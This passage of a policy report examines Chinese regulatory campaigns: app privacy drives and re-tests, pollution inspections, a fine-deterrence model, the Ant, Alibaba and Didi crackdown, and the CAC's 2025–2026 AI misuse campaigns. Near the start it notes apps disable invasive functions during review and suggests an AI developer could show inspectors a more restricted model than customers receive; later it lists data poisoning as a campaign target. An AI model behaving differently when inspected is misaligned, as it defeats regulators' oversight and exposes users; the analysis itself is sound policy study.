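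Six engineers worried that companies were evading the reviews. One said that most companies control some functions from their own servers, switch off invasive ones while a store reviews the app, and switch them back on after approval. "Most" is one person's estimate, but the trick is simple, and the stores have no practical way to monitor remote changes after approval. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers could similarly give inspectors a more restricted version than customers get.

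Even honest companies struggle to keep an app compliant. A security tester explained that new features can break the rules after an app has passed, and concluded that "there is no absolute and long-term privacy compliance".

### What tests of the apps show

*Before and after China's new Data Laws* (Kollnig, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives some independent evidence about the early years. It compared two versions of 634 Chinese iPhone apps, one from early 2020 and one from late 2021. The share that asked for consent to data practices rose from about 22% to 45%. But the average app went from 4.7 to 4.9 tracking libraries, which are components that collect data on users' behaviour. In 2021 the average app contacted 3.4 tracking addresses before the user had agreed to anything, down only slightly from 3.7 in 2020. About three quarters of the apps that asked for consent offered only a yes or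 no, and these usually closed if the user refused.

Companies had changed what a user or inspector sees first, but had changed much less about how their apps tracked people. Kollnig and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused either result. China passed its main privacy law in 2021, but Apple also tightened its own tracking rules that April. The comparison may understate what the drives achieved, because it leaves out apps that disappeared from Apple's store between the two dates and because the first drive had already begun when the earlier versions came out.

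Official re-tests provide more recent evidence. On 30 October 2026 the police ministry's test centre named 35 apps for illegally collecting and using personal information, according to 国家网络安全通报中心's *公安部计算机信息系统安全产品质量监督检验中心检测发现35款违法违规收集使用个人信息的移动应用* (2026). Five weeks later, five of them still failed a re-test, and app stores had removed them, as 龙华网's *官方通报！40款App被“点名”，速自查* (2026) reports.

In other rounds, a higher share of apps failed again. The October notice listed 15 of the 42 apps on the centre's previous list as still having problems. In June, 8 of 41 did, according to 每日经济新闻's *公安部计算机信息系统安全产品质量监督检验中心检测发现40款违法违规收集使用个人信息的移动应用* (2026). The national computer-virus centre, which publishes separate lists, reported 24 of 72 in August, in 国家网络安全通报中心's *国家计算机病毒应急处理中心检测发现75款违法违规收集使用个人信息的移动应用* (2026). Across the four rounds, 52 of 190 apps (27%) failed again after the authorities had publicly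 named them.

Most companies fix their apps after regulators name them on an official list, but more than a quarter do not. This is little evidence of whether the fixes last, because companies can expect the re-test and the notices give no later results for the apps that passed. To find out, inspectors would have to test the apps again unannounced after six months or a year, using phones and accounts that the company could not recognise as belonging to inspectors.

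The virus centre also keeps finding new violators. It named 70 apps in August 2025, according to National Law Review's *China NGO Identifies 70 Apps in Violation of National Privacy Law* (2025), and 75 a year later. The next three lists had 82, 84 and 86 apps, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Flags 82 Apps Including Financial and Healthcare Platforms* (2026), 第一财经's *国家计算机病毒应急处理中心检测发现84款违法违规收集使用个人信息的移动应用* (2026) and 每日经济新闻's *国家计算机病毒应急处理中心检测发现86款违法违规收集使用个人信息的移动应用* (2026). Of the 82 apps on the September list, 49 had failed to disclose what their SDKs collected, a problem the drives have targeted for years.

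These numbers do not show that violations are increasing. The August notice doesn't give the number of apps tested, and the similar length of the lists may reflect how many apps the centre can process in a month. The 75 apps listed in August included the AI assistant of StepFun, a Shanghai model developer. The centre listed the assistant for lacking safeguards such as encryption. The drives can therefore reach an AI company, but this finding was about how the app protected data, not the capabilities of the model behind it.

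### Repeated inspections of polluting factories

*Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, the study of central pollution inspections, also has the best evidence on what happens between campaigns. It uses 16,870 yearly observations of industrial firms from 2014 to 2018. Automatic monitors in the firms' smokestacks measured dust, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides hourly, so the researchers could count how often each firm exceeded the legal limits. Central inspection teams visited every province in 2016 and 2017, staying about a month in each. In this first round, the authorities punished about 29,000 enterprises and held more than 18,000 officials accountable.

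The researchers measured how much more often influential firms broke the limits by comparing firms in the same province with different shares of their city's industrial output, adjusting for each firm's total output, industry and type of ownership. In 2014–2016, each additional percentage point in a firm's share of city output was associated with roughly 7% more violations. (The paper's text gives 0.07%, but its regression implies the larger figure.) In 2017–2018, the estimate was close to zero.

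By 2018, which fell between two rounds of inspections, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The study attributes this to deterrence. After the first round, the central government announced that inspections would continue regularly, so firms and local officials had reason to comply even when no inspectors were present.

The sauce maker Laoganma, a major taxpayer in the city of Guiyang, is the study's main example. The local government had taken over responsibility for the company's pollution and signed a contract that restricted inspections of its plant. When the central team arrived in 2017, it received 19 complaints about greasy fumes in three days. After repeated meetings with officials, Laoganma reportedly introduced new technology and relocated its factory.

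The study suggests that repeated campaigns can weaken local favouritism for at least a year, the only interval between rounds that it covers. It doesn't show that they keep pollution low, because it measured the gap between influential firms and others, which would also close if the other firms became dirtier. It also compared two periods without a control group of firms that escaped inspection, at a time when environmental protection was already becoming a higher priority.

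As with these inspections, companies can now expect the app drives to return. Jiang calls the 2026 drive an annual campaign, and the lists come out about once a month. Li, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, reports that after regulators in Beijing randomly audited 197 apps in 2025, the CAC planned routine inspections there. Mondaq's *Data Newsletter* reports that the CAC also published draft rules in January 2026 on how apps collect and use personal information. App privacy enforcement is therefore moving from occasional campaigns towards permanent supervision.

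The main difference between pollution enforcement and app privacy enforcement is monitoring. Smokestack monitors keep recording in months when no inspector is present, whereas an app review covers one version on one day. Firms can sometimes switch a monitor off, but the environment ministry requires cameras beside the equipment and checks for odd readings. A factory also takes time to change its equipment, while an app company can change a setting remotely in seconds.

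Software is in some ways easier to regulate than factories, where each inspection covers only one site. Millions of people may use the same version of an app, so one good test can protect all of them, and one corrected SDK can fix many apps. But these advantages depend on the public version behaving like the one inspectors saw.

### Why a company might comply for two months a year

An example with invented numbers shows when campaigns make sense. Suppose following a rule costs a company 100,000 yuan a month and the fine for breaking it is 600,000 yuan. The company complies in any month when the expected fine (the chance of detection multiplied by the fine) is higher than the cost of complying.

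In the ten ordinary months, the chance of detection is 2%, so the expected fine is 12,000 yuan and the company ignores the rule. In the two campaign months, the chance rises to 50% and the expected fine to 300,000 yuan, so the company complies.

If the regulator instead spreads the same inspections evenly over the year, the chance of detection is 10% every month and the expected fine is 60,000 yuan. This is less than the cost of compliance, so the company never complies. With few inspectors and a modest fine, the campaign produces two months of compliance, while steady enforcement produces none.

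Doubling the fine to 1.2 million yuan reverses the result. Under steady enforcement the expected fine is now 120,000 yuan a month, and the company complies all year. Under the campaign pattern it is 24,000 yuan in ordinary months and 600,000 in campaign months, so the company still complies for only two months. The same calculation works for other fines:

| Fine (yuan) | Months of compliance with campaigns | Months of compliance with steady enforcement |
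|---|---|---|
| Below 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 200,000 to 1 million | 2 | 0 |
| 1 million to 5 million | 2 | 12 |
| Above 5 million | 12 | 12 |

A regulator with few inspectors and low fines may therefore be right to use campaigns. But campaigns leave the public unprotected for ten months of the year, which matters far more when the harm is irreversible. In the third row, the regulator could close the ten-month gap without hiring more inspectors.

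The example assumes that every detected violation leads to a fine, but in the app drives a company usually gets a chance to correct the problem first. If only one detected violation in ten led to the fine of 600,000 yuan, the expected fine in a campaign month would fall from 300,000 to 30,000 yuan. The company would then do better to ignore the rule until an inspector named the company. Bad publicity or the risk of removal from app stores could still persuade it to comply sooner, especially if it depends on new users.

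The company in the example knows when a campaign is under way. If it couldn't tell, it would face an average detection chance of 10% every month, just as under steady enforcement. It would then comply all year if the fine were 1.2 million yuan, and never if the fine were 600,000.

If campaign inspectors could check records from the months between campaigns, and had more than a one-in-six chance of catching each month's violation, even the smaller fine of 600,000 yuan would be enough to make the company comply all year. Factory monitors provide such records. App stores could keep every version that a company submits, but those copies wouldn't show which functions the company had switched on remotely.

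Finally, the example assumes that the company can stop and restart compliance at no cost. But a consent screen costs little to keep once engineers have built it, so it may well outlast the campaign. Giving up tracking data costs the company revenue every month, so it always has a reason to start collecting the data again. That would fit what Kollnig and colleagues found in 2021, when twice as many apps asked for consent but their tracking libraries remained.

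## The action against large platforms from 2020 to 2022

Most companies that regulators named in the content and privacy drives got a warning and a deadline. Between November 2020 and July 2022, regulators took much harsher action against three of China's most successful private companies: Ant, a payments and lending group; its affiliate Alibaba, the country's largest online retailer; and Didi, a ride-hailing company. For years the government had promoted the industry they led and had often held back from regulating it. The crackdown came suddenly, and by early 2023 it was easing.

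### Rules that went unenforced

*Agility Over Stability*, by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2022), describes the lenient years in detail. In some areas there were no clear rules to enforce. Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, operated in a legal grey area until the central bank recognised online payment companies in 2010, and ride-hailing had no clear legal status until 2016. No regulator was clearly in charge of peer-to-peer lending sites, which match private lenders with borrowers, and their number grew from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015. One of the largest, Ezubao, turned out to be a Ponzi scheme that had cost more than 900,000 users almost 50 billion yuan, and protests broke out in 34 cities.

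In other areas, regulators did not enforce existing laws. Alibaba and Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the antitrust authority. Many Chinese technology companies use a "variable interest entity", in which foreign investors own an offshore company that controls the Chinese business through contracts instead of shares. This gets round limits on foreign investment in the internet sector. Government departments avoided regulating these structures because doing so might have implied that they were legal.

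Regulators were just as reluctant to act on exclusive dealing. In 2015 the retailer JD.com accused Alibaba of making merchants "choose one from two", meaning they could sell on Alibaba's platform or a rival's but not both. The antitrust authority did not open a formal antitrust investigation. It relied instead on other laws with low maximum fines, which companies paid as a cost of doing business.

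JD.com's complaint is good evidence of forbearance, because the authority knew about the conduct and had a stronger law available. The Anti-Monopoly Law had been in force since 2008, and in 2015 another agency used it to fine the American chipmaker Qualcomm about 6 billion yuan. The contrast suggests favouritism towards a domestic company but doesn't prove it, because Qualcomm's conduct was different.

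Zhang attributes the leniency to support from the top leadership, official caution and lobbying. The government's annual work reports from 2018 to 2020 promised "accommodative and prudential" regulation of new industries. Officials' careers depended on superiors who wanted growth, and Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign had made them afraid to take the initiative. Companies hired former regulators and sold early stakes to investors with political connections. While lawmakers were drafting the E-Commerce Law, Alibaba and Tencent sent their own reports to Xi and Premier Li Keqiang. The final version, passed in 2018, dropped or weakened many of the stricter duties for platforms.

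### Ant's halted listing, November 2020

Ant was about to raise $36 billion by listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest share offering ever, according to BOFIT's *Chinese officials scupper Ant Group's IPO at the last minute* (2020). It had also become China's largest retail lender. Euromoney's *Shanghai Stock Exchange delays Ant's IPO* puts its consumer lending at 1.7 trillion yuan by June 2020. Banks supplied almost 98% of the money, so Ant would have lost little if borrowers defaulted.

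On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant, gave a speech in Shanghai attacking Chinese financial regulation. He accused state banks of having a "pawn shop" mentality and called the international agreements on bank safety a club for the elderly. A week later, the financial stability committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that all financial activity must come under regulation, the Hong Kong news site Finet reports. On 2 November the central bank, the banking and insurance regulator, the securities regulator and the foreign-exchange administration summoned Ma for a regulatory talk, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

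The same day, regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders provide at least 30% of each loan they funded jointly with a bank. If the rule had applied to all 1.7 trillion yuan of Ant's lending, Ant's own share would have risen from about 34 billion yuan to 510 billion. Ant's two consumer-loan products brought in 39% of its revenue in the first half of the year, according to Huanqiu.

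On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites Article 26 of the rules for registering new shares on its technology board and Article 60 of its own review rules. It says Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing because of the talk with regulators and the changed regulatory environment. It doesn't accuse Ant of breaking any law. Regulators had created the legal grounds for the suspension themselves, mostly in the previous day.

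Ma's speech was apparently the trigger. It reportedly infuriated senior leaders, and a newspaper affiliated with the central bank published three rebuttals within days. But the central bank had been drafting tighter rules for companies like Ant since 2018, so the speech probably explains the timing better than it explains the policy.

### Alibaba's fine, April 2021

On 11 December 2020 the Politburo prioritized strengthening antitrust regulation and preventing the "excessive expansion of capital". Less than two weeks later, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) announced that it was investigating Alibaba for the practice that JD.com had complained about five years earlier. On 10 April 2021 SAMR fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), about three times the previous antitrust record, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Fined $2.8 Billion in Landmark China Antitrust Ruling*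 (2021).

The law firm CMS's *SAMR Imposed Record Fine on Alibaba for Abuse of Dominant Position* (2021) summarises SAMR's findings that Alibaba had more than half of the Chinese market for online retail platforms and had used incentives and penalties since 2015 to keep merchants off competing platforms. Article 17 of the Anti-Monopoly Law forbids dominant companies from doing this. The Chinese technology site Laoyaoba explains that the law allowed a fine of between 1% and 10% of the previous year's sales. SAMR fined Alibaba 4% of its 2019 sales in China. The 10% maximum would have been 45.6 billion yuan.

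SAMR said it had acted on tip-offs. Tip-offs can't explain why it waited until December 2020, since it or its predecessors had known of the accusation for years. The Politburo's new priority and Ma's conflict with the financial regulators are more likely reasons for the timing.

Along with the fine, SAMR gave Alibaba 16 compliance requests and told it to report on its compliance every year for three years. SAMR and other agencies then summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to end exclusionary practices. All 34 companies publicly promised to comply.

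### Didi's app removals and fine, 2021–2022

Didi listed in New York at the end of June 2021. According to press reports that Zhang cites, the CAC had advised it to delay the listing and examine its data security first. On 2 July, two days after the listing, the CAC began a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. By then Didi had raised $4.4 billion, according to CGTN's *Ride-hailing giant Didi to be removed from app stores* (2021). On 4 July the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. SCMP's *China fines Didi Global US$1.2 billion, ends year-long probe* reports that stores removed 26 Didi apps that month.

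The CAC based the review on national security law but removed the app under the Cybersecurity Law, for illegally collecting personal information, according to China Daily's *Didi removed from application stores* (2021). Inside Privacy's *China Initiates Cybersecurity Review of Didi Chuxing* found it unclear whether the two actions were connected, and noted that in May the CAC had ordered 105 other apps to correct excessive data collection. Those apps got a chance to fix the problem, but Didi's was removed from the stores two days after the review began.

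The investigation ended on 21 July 2022 with a fine of 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for Didi and 1 million yuan each for its chief executive and president. The official statements, translated in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses* (Webster, 2022), list 16 violations. Didi had illegally collected almost 12 million screenshots from users' phones and gathered 107 million facial-recognition records beyond what it needed. The CAC also accused the company of pretending to comply with regulators' orders. It said Didi's data handling had seriously affected national security, but it kept the details secret.

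The CAC relied on three laws, two of which took effect only after the review began. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022), Mingli Shi argues that the size of the fine depended on one of those two, the personal information law, which allows penalties of up to 5% of annual turnover. Shi objects that the CAC applied this law retroactively. The CAC would presumably answer that the violations had begun in 2015 and were still going on.

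Didi's fine was close to the legal maximum, at about 4.6% of the 2021 revenue reported in SCMP's *Ride-hailing giant Didi Global narrows losses despite China's cybersecurity fine*. Alibaba's fine was less than half of its legal maximum. SAMR published a detailed decision on Alibaba, but Jamie Horsley points out in the DigiChina forum that the CAC published nothing comparable on Didi and did not explain how it calculated the fine.

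Given its timing, the New York listing is the most likely trigger, although the official account never mentions it. Didi had been collecting data in these ways for six years before the CAC acted.

### The easing and what remained

The leadership signalled a change before the Didi case was over, when a Politburo meeting in April 2022 called for officials to complete the rectification of platforms and move to regular supervision. Didi also gave up its New York listing, telling shareholders that it had to leave the exchange to complete the review and resume normal business, as Coco Feng of the South China Morning Post reports. China Policy's *Didi fined C¥8 bn for data security breaches* reports that many experts saw the fine as a sign that the data crackdown was about to end.

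In January 2023 regulators let Didi register new users again after an 18-month restriction, according to Caixin's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users* (2023). Didi's market share had fallen from 90% before the crackdown to 70% between March and August 2022.

Regulators continued to enforce the antitrust law they had once ignored. In November 2021 SAMR's antitrust bureau rose to vice-ministerial rank, with reported plans to expand from about 40 officials to 150 within five years. SAMR had also begun to penalise companies for failing to report past acquisitions, though the maximum fine was only 500,000 yuan. More recently, the authorities have opened a campaign against excessive price competition between platforms. It uses a list of 49 prohibited practices, according to Caixin's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026). Such a list gives companies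 a much clearer idea of what to avoid than a warning about the expansion of capital.

### Zhang's explanation of the cycle

Zhang (2024), in *High Wire*, sees the crackdown as the product of a system that regularly swings between laxity and harshness. The book calls this system a "dynamic pyramid" with three features: hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Together with the earlier article, it describes a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

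1. Top leaders set a goal, such as growth in the digital economy. Regulators avoid actions that could harm it, and companies lobby to keep things that way.
2. Problems build up. Censorship mutes public complaints, and officials are slow to report bad news, so leaders learn about the problems late.
3. A crisis or open challenge gets the leaders' attention, and they signal that they want action.
4. Agencies compete to show loyalty and gain power. Courts seldom restrain them, so they do more than the original problem requires.
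5. Investors lose confidence and growth suffers. Leaders still need growth to justify their rule, so they relax the pressure.

Several details of the crackdown fit the fourth step well. SAMR's requests to Alibaba covered data and consumer protection as well as competition. JD.com, which had complained about Alibaba, also promised to obey laws on advertising and prices. The central bank published draft rules that mentioned breaking up payment companies, although the Anti-Monopoly Law did not provide that remedy for abuse of dominance. The CAC gained a role in approving foreign listings. Shi argues that the agency also took the Didi decision alone, although the personal information law gave it only a coordinating role.

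The second step fits the record less well. The central bank had worked on rules for Ant for two years and published some of them before the listing, and JD.com had made its complaint in 2015. Leaders may have missed how serious the problems were, but they could also have known and decided that growth mattered more. Better reporting to Beijing would bring earlier enforcement if poor information caused the delay, but it might change nothing if leaders were knowingly accepting the risk.

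The fifth step also needs more explanation. Yukyung Yeo (2025), in a review of *High Wire*, summarises the book's argument as a loop in which damaged market confidence is used to justify further state intervention. A loss of confidence could therefore lead to either easing or more control, and the model doesn't explain which to expect. It also can't predict when a crackdown will start, because almost any scandal could look like the trigger afterwards.

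### Rival explanations

Financial risk is a strong explanation for the action against Ant. Officials had just seen what could happen when peer-to-peer lenders grew without supervision, and the central bank would have had to help rescue any banks that Ant's loans damaged. But the securities regulator had fast-tracked Ant's application to list because a huge listing would help Shanghai's new technology board. The financial risk was long-standing, so it doesn't explain why the authorities changed course two days before trading was due to start. It also has little to do with the actions against Alibaba and Didi, which concerned merchants and passengers.

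Concern about data security may explain the action against Didi, because a foreign listing could have exposed sensitive data to American regulators, who were demanding more access to Chinese companies' audit papers. However, the published violations mostly concern ordinary privacy, and outsiders can't check the national security findings because they are secret. Data security also doesn't explain Alibaba's fine.

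A third view, and the only one of the three that covers all the cases, is that the Party wanted political control over private capital. It fits the Politburo's slogan, the reaction to Ma's speech and the punishment of Didi for ignoring advice. It would also explain why state-backed funds and companies later took "golden shares" in important subsidiaries of technology groups, which gave the government more say over their content and business decisions. Zhang describes this development in The Strategist's interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*.

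But a wish for control can explain almost any action against a private company, and it doesn't explain why the same leadership tolerated these companies for so long or later let them recover. Some of the measures also had clear economic purposes, such as lower fees for merchants and better conditions for delivery drivers. Zhang thinks a desire to reduce inequality connects many of the policies after 2020.

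Some commentators attribute the crackdown to factional fighting. This is plausible in Ant's case, because an official investigation reportedly found members of the political elite among its investors. But little public evidence supports the explanation, and The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic* remarks on the almost conspiratorial tone of such accounts.

The explanations based on financial risk, data security and political control mostly concern why leaders acted. Zhang's model explains why action came late, spread quickly to other agencies and went further than the first problem required. The best account probably combines the two: each company had created a real regulatory problem, which officials tolerated until there was a public challenge to the authorities. Ant clearly made such a challenge and Didi probably did, but Alibaba made none of its own unless Ma's speech counts.

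### How little protection favour gave

The three cases are strong evidence that neither size nor official favour guarantees protection in China. One regulator was speeding up Ant's listing until days before other officials stopped it. Alibaba had powerful investors and had helped shape the law for its industry. Didi dominated its market but could not sign up new customers for a year and a half.

It is less certain that leaders act whenever they see a threat. Observers mostly infer what leaders saw as a threat from timing and press reports, and companies that posed a threat but escaped punishment would leave little public trace. Favoured companies also kept some influence during the crackdown. SAMR's draft antitrust guidelines of November 2020 would have made it easier to prove that a platform was dominant, but the final version three months later left out the most controversial provisions.

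The state's view of which companies were valuable was also changing. Zhang finds that the crackdown steered investors away from consumer internet businesses and towards "hard tech", the technologies China needs to compete with the United States. Leaders may have found it easier to punish a shopping platform than a company they considered essential to that competition. AI developers are closer to the second kind.

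### The economic cost and later caution

Technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, according to the interview in The Strategist. Alibaba's New York shares fell 8% on the day the exchange halted Ant's listing. Zhang argues that the crackdown did little good, damaged investors' confidence, reduced investment in consumer technology and may even have strengthened the companies that already dominated the market.

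Part of the lost market value had other causes. The United States was threatening to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges, and Covid outbreaks were hurting business in China. Didi's revenue fell by 19% in 2022, but its customers were also travelling less because of Covid. A fall in share prices doesn't measure harm to the whole economy, because merchants may gain when a platform has to charge them less.

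The evidence that these costs made officials more cautious is mostly circumstantial. Regulators eased the pressure during an economic slowdown, which China Policy says was pushing Beijing to make regulation more predictable. But by 2023 regulators had obtained much of what they wanted, including new laws, larger agencies and Didi's delisting from the New York Stock Exchange, so they might have eased the pressure even if the economy had been strong.

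Zhang sees the same cycle starting again with AI, where regulators have been lenient so that Chinese companies can compete, and warns that this could lead to a regulatory crisis later. Yeo doubts that the leniency will last, given the leadership's concern with security and the CAC's tight control of online content. In *The Platform State*, a 2026 Sinica interview about the Chinese economy, Zhang and the management scholar Alex Yang describe a more deliberate state that encourages fierce competition in new industries and then steps in to moderate it. On that view, a lenient period may be planned, although officials could still realize too late that they had misjudged a risk.

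## The 2025 and 2026 campaigns against AI misuse

The CAC has run a special action against AI misuse in both 2025 and 2026, despite the leniency Zhang sees towards AI companies. Both drives began on 30 April and had two phases. The first phase dealt mainly with AI products and the companies behind them, and the second with what people made using those products. The authorities acted against thousands of products and removed millions of posts. But cyberattack is the only potentially catastrophic danger named in the 14 targets that the CAC set in 2026.

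### The 2025 drive

The Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (the CAC's Party name) announced a three-month campaign against AI misuse on 30 April 2025, according to Xinhua's *China launches special crackdown on abuse of AI technology* (2025). China IP Law Update's *China Launches Special Campaign* (2025) quotes the CAC's aims for each phase. In the first, officials would clean up illegal AI applications, tighten the labelling of AI-made content and push platforms to get better at detecting it. The second targeted people who used AI to impersonate others or to spread rumours, false information and pornography (China Daily, 2025). The Next Web describes abuses such as scams in which fraudsters posed as the victim's relatives, and AI likenesses that "resurrected" dead people without consent.

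On 20 June the CAC reported that, in the campaign's first phase, officials had dealt with more than 3,500 violations involving AI products, removed more than 960,000 items of content and acted against more than 3,700 accounts (Jiang, 2025, *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*). Local offices also cut off the channels sellers used to market illegal AI products (Digital Policy Alert, 2025, *China*).

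Some of the penalties were for missing paperwork. Shanghai's cyberspace office penalised three AI apps that had opened to the public without filing, and officials in Zhejiang ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not had a security assessment. By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed their filing, and The Next Web reports that many more had not. An official can prove this kind of violation by checking the register, without examining what the model can do.

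### Enforcement between the two drives

The pressure on AI content continued after the 2025 drive ended. Rules that took effect in September 2025 require AI-made text, images, audio and video to carry visible or embedded labels. On 12 February 2026 the CAC concluded investigations into several platforms that had spread unlabelled AI content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026).

The CAC announced its labelling case against ByteDance's Jianying, Cat Box and Jimeng AI on 28 April, two days before the new campaign. Jiang (2026) reports in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that recent inspections had found violations of the Cybersecurity Law and of the rules on generative AI and labelling. The authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible. Reuters notes that the CAC gave no details, so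 outsiders don't know how many people it penalised or whether they lost money or their jobs.

These cases show that officials also checked labelling outside campaign months, so enforcement didn't simply stop when a campaign ended. A few published cases can't show how often officials inspected AI products between campaigns. A missing label is also one of the easiest AI violations to find, because an inspector can generate an image and look at it.

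On 3 April 2026 the CAC also published draft rules that would require consent to use a person's likeness in digital humans, the AI-made characters that present videos or talk to customers. A week later it issued measures on chatbots that imitate a human personality. These took effect on 15 July, midway through the 2026 campaign. The Next Web concludes that the second campaign had considerably more legal force than the first. That is probably right for labels, likenesses and AI companions, but it doesn't follow that officials had gained much more power over a model with dangerous scientific or technical abilities.

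### The 14 targets of the 2026 drive

The 2026 notice, which GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action* gives in a rough English translation, set seven targets for each phase of a four-month campaign. The targets for phase one were:

1. **Unregistered models:** companies that had not filed a large model when the rules required it.
2. **Weak safety and filtering:** models without built-in safety measures or guardrails, models with "deviations in value orientation", and filters that let illegal or harmful information through.
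3. **Training data:** poorly screened data, illegal material, unauthorised use of other people's text, images, audio or video, and a shortage of high-quality data.
4. **Data poisoning:** altered training data, forged authoritative sources, and marketing that manipulates chatbots' answers, as well as the sale of tools and lessons for doing this.
5. **Missing labels:** unlabelled or badly labelled AI content, and services that remove labels.
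6. **Illegal uses of AI:** cyberattacks, unauthorised face and voice cloning, digital humans that offer medical or financial advice, and agents that steal user data or account keys.
7. **Open-source security:** online communities that fail to verify users' identities, review the datasets and model code people upload, or deal promptly with "high-risk" datasets and models.

Phase two covered what people did with AI:

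1. **Distorted classics and "digital swill":** vulgar rewritings of literature and film, and incoherent or worthless AI content.
2. **False information:** rumours about politics, policy and emergencies, fake official announcements, and unfounded claims about subjects such as medicine, law and finance.
3. **Impersonation:** face and voice swaps, synthetic intimate images, and misuse of dead people's likenesses.
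4. **Violent and vulgar material:** gore, frightening images and sexually suggestive pictures or stories.
5. **Harm to minors:** content that mocks or bullies children, shows them pregnant or fighting, or puts violence into cartoons.
6. **Fake public opinion:** automated accounts that post in bulk, inflate traffic figures and manufacture trending topics.
7. **Illegal AI products:** counterfeit AI apps, adult chat, "one-click undressing" and AI fortune-telling.

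MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) lists data poisoning and security threats from digital humans and AI agents as additions to the previous year's drive. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) reports that phase one aimed to improve governance "at the source". Phase one reached further into AI development than most earlier Qinglang drives, because it targeted training data and model safety as well as finished posts.

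The notice lists cyberattacks, missing labels and AI fortune-telling as prominent problems without ranking them. It also sets no threshold for adequate safety measures, such as the share of harmful requests that a model must refuse. Local officials therefore had wide discretion over both priorities and standards.

One item, training data that lacks breadth or high-quality text, isn't really misuse and may simply produce a mediocre model. Its inclusion suggests that the CAC also wanted to improve Chinese AI, which fits the campaign's stated aim of promoting the industry's "healthy and orderly development".

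### Results of phase one

On 6 July the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts. It said it had also removed more than six million items of content, 1,300 "AI goods" and nine open-source datasets. The goods were probably listings on shopping sites, since the notice had targeted the sale of poisoning tools and lessons on those sites.

The table compares these totals with those from the first phase of 2025 and the second phase of 2026. All the figures are minimums except the number of datasets.

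| | 2025, phase one | 2026, phase one | 2026, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 20 June 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| AI products, sites or apps | 3,500 | 14,000 | 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | 960,000 | 6 million | 5.61 million |
| Accounts | 3,700 | 26,000 | 49,000 |
| AI goods | Not reported | 1,300 | Not reported |
| Open-source datasets | Not reported | 9 | Not reported |

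The 2026 phase had run for 67 days when the CAC reported, compared with 51 days in 2025. Officials acted against about three times as many products per day as in 2025, and about five times as many items and accounts. They had a longer list of targets and more rules to enforce. There were probably also more AI products and AI-made posts, so the increase doesn't show that a given violator was more likely to get caught.

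State media sometimes make the action against AI products sound more severe than it was. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), on the German site of the state portal China.org.cn, reports that the authorities took all 14,000 products off the internet and blocked all 26,000 accounts. The Chinese original uses only the broader phrase "acted against".

The CAC also gave examples of how provinces had carried out the campaign. According to Xinhua, Shanghai set different requirements for different types of platform and helped platforms improve their complaint systems. Jiangsu opened its own reporting channel for five kinds of violation, including data poisoning and missing labels. The CAC didn't report how many products each province had acted against. It also didn't break down the national totals by target, so it's unclear whether, for example, most of the 14,000 products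 were unregistered chatbots or products with poor filters.

### The developers named in July

The July notice names five companies, all as examples of firms that improved their controls: Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek. It doesn't accuse any of them of a violation or report a penalty against them.

The Chinese text names the companies after the totals and the provincial examples. That passage first says that major platforms had actively met their responsibilities and tightened their controls, then gives one measure for each company. For example, MiniMax's was blocking malware requests, and Alibaba's was better matching of digital fingerprints (codes that identify known files) and better keyword blocking.

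A headline in Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, reports "enforcement results" of an investigation "involving Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu, and DeepSeek" (Xiyu is MiniMax's Chinese name). Someone who read only the headline could easily conclude that the CAC had investigated and punished these five companies. The German report is much closer to the Chinese text. It mentions three of the five and describes them as large platforms that had stepped up their compliance efforts.

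All platforms had to inspect and correct themselves during the campaign, so some of the five may have found and fixed their own violations. The CAC may also have told them privately what to change. It didn't say why it chose these companies or whether its officials had tested the new controls. The notice is good evidence that the CAC wanted to present the five as models of cooperation, but poor evidence that their products were safe. Because it lists only a few good examples, it also can't show whether the CAC is holding back from enforcing the rules against any of them.

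### Phase two and the accounts that officials penalised

On 2 September, just after the campaign's planned four months had ended, the CAC reported on phase two. Cyberspace authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against more than 49,000 accounts, and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. The CAC doesn't appear to have published a later total for the whole campaign.

These totals appear to be separate from phase one's. If so, the campaign removed about 11.6 million items and led to action against about 75,000 accounts. The shift from products to accounts fits the plan for phase two, which mainly targeted people who used AI to make objectionable content.

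This campaign may overlap with others. In July the authorities had begun the four-month drive to protect minors, which covered "toxic" AI animations and inappropriate AI personas, according to the OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors* (2026). Both drives therefore targeted AI cartoons that exposed children to violence. The CAC didn't explain in its notice whether a deleted cartoon could count toward both totals.

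The September notice, carried by the state portal China.com.cn, is much more specific than the July one about who got into trouble. It lists 23 social media accounts in six groups, with part of each name hidden:

- Four had used AI to rework classics such as *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West* into lurid stories.
- Four had spread false information, including invented disaster and rescue scenes, superstition, and digital humans whose sales pitches misled elderly people.
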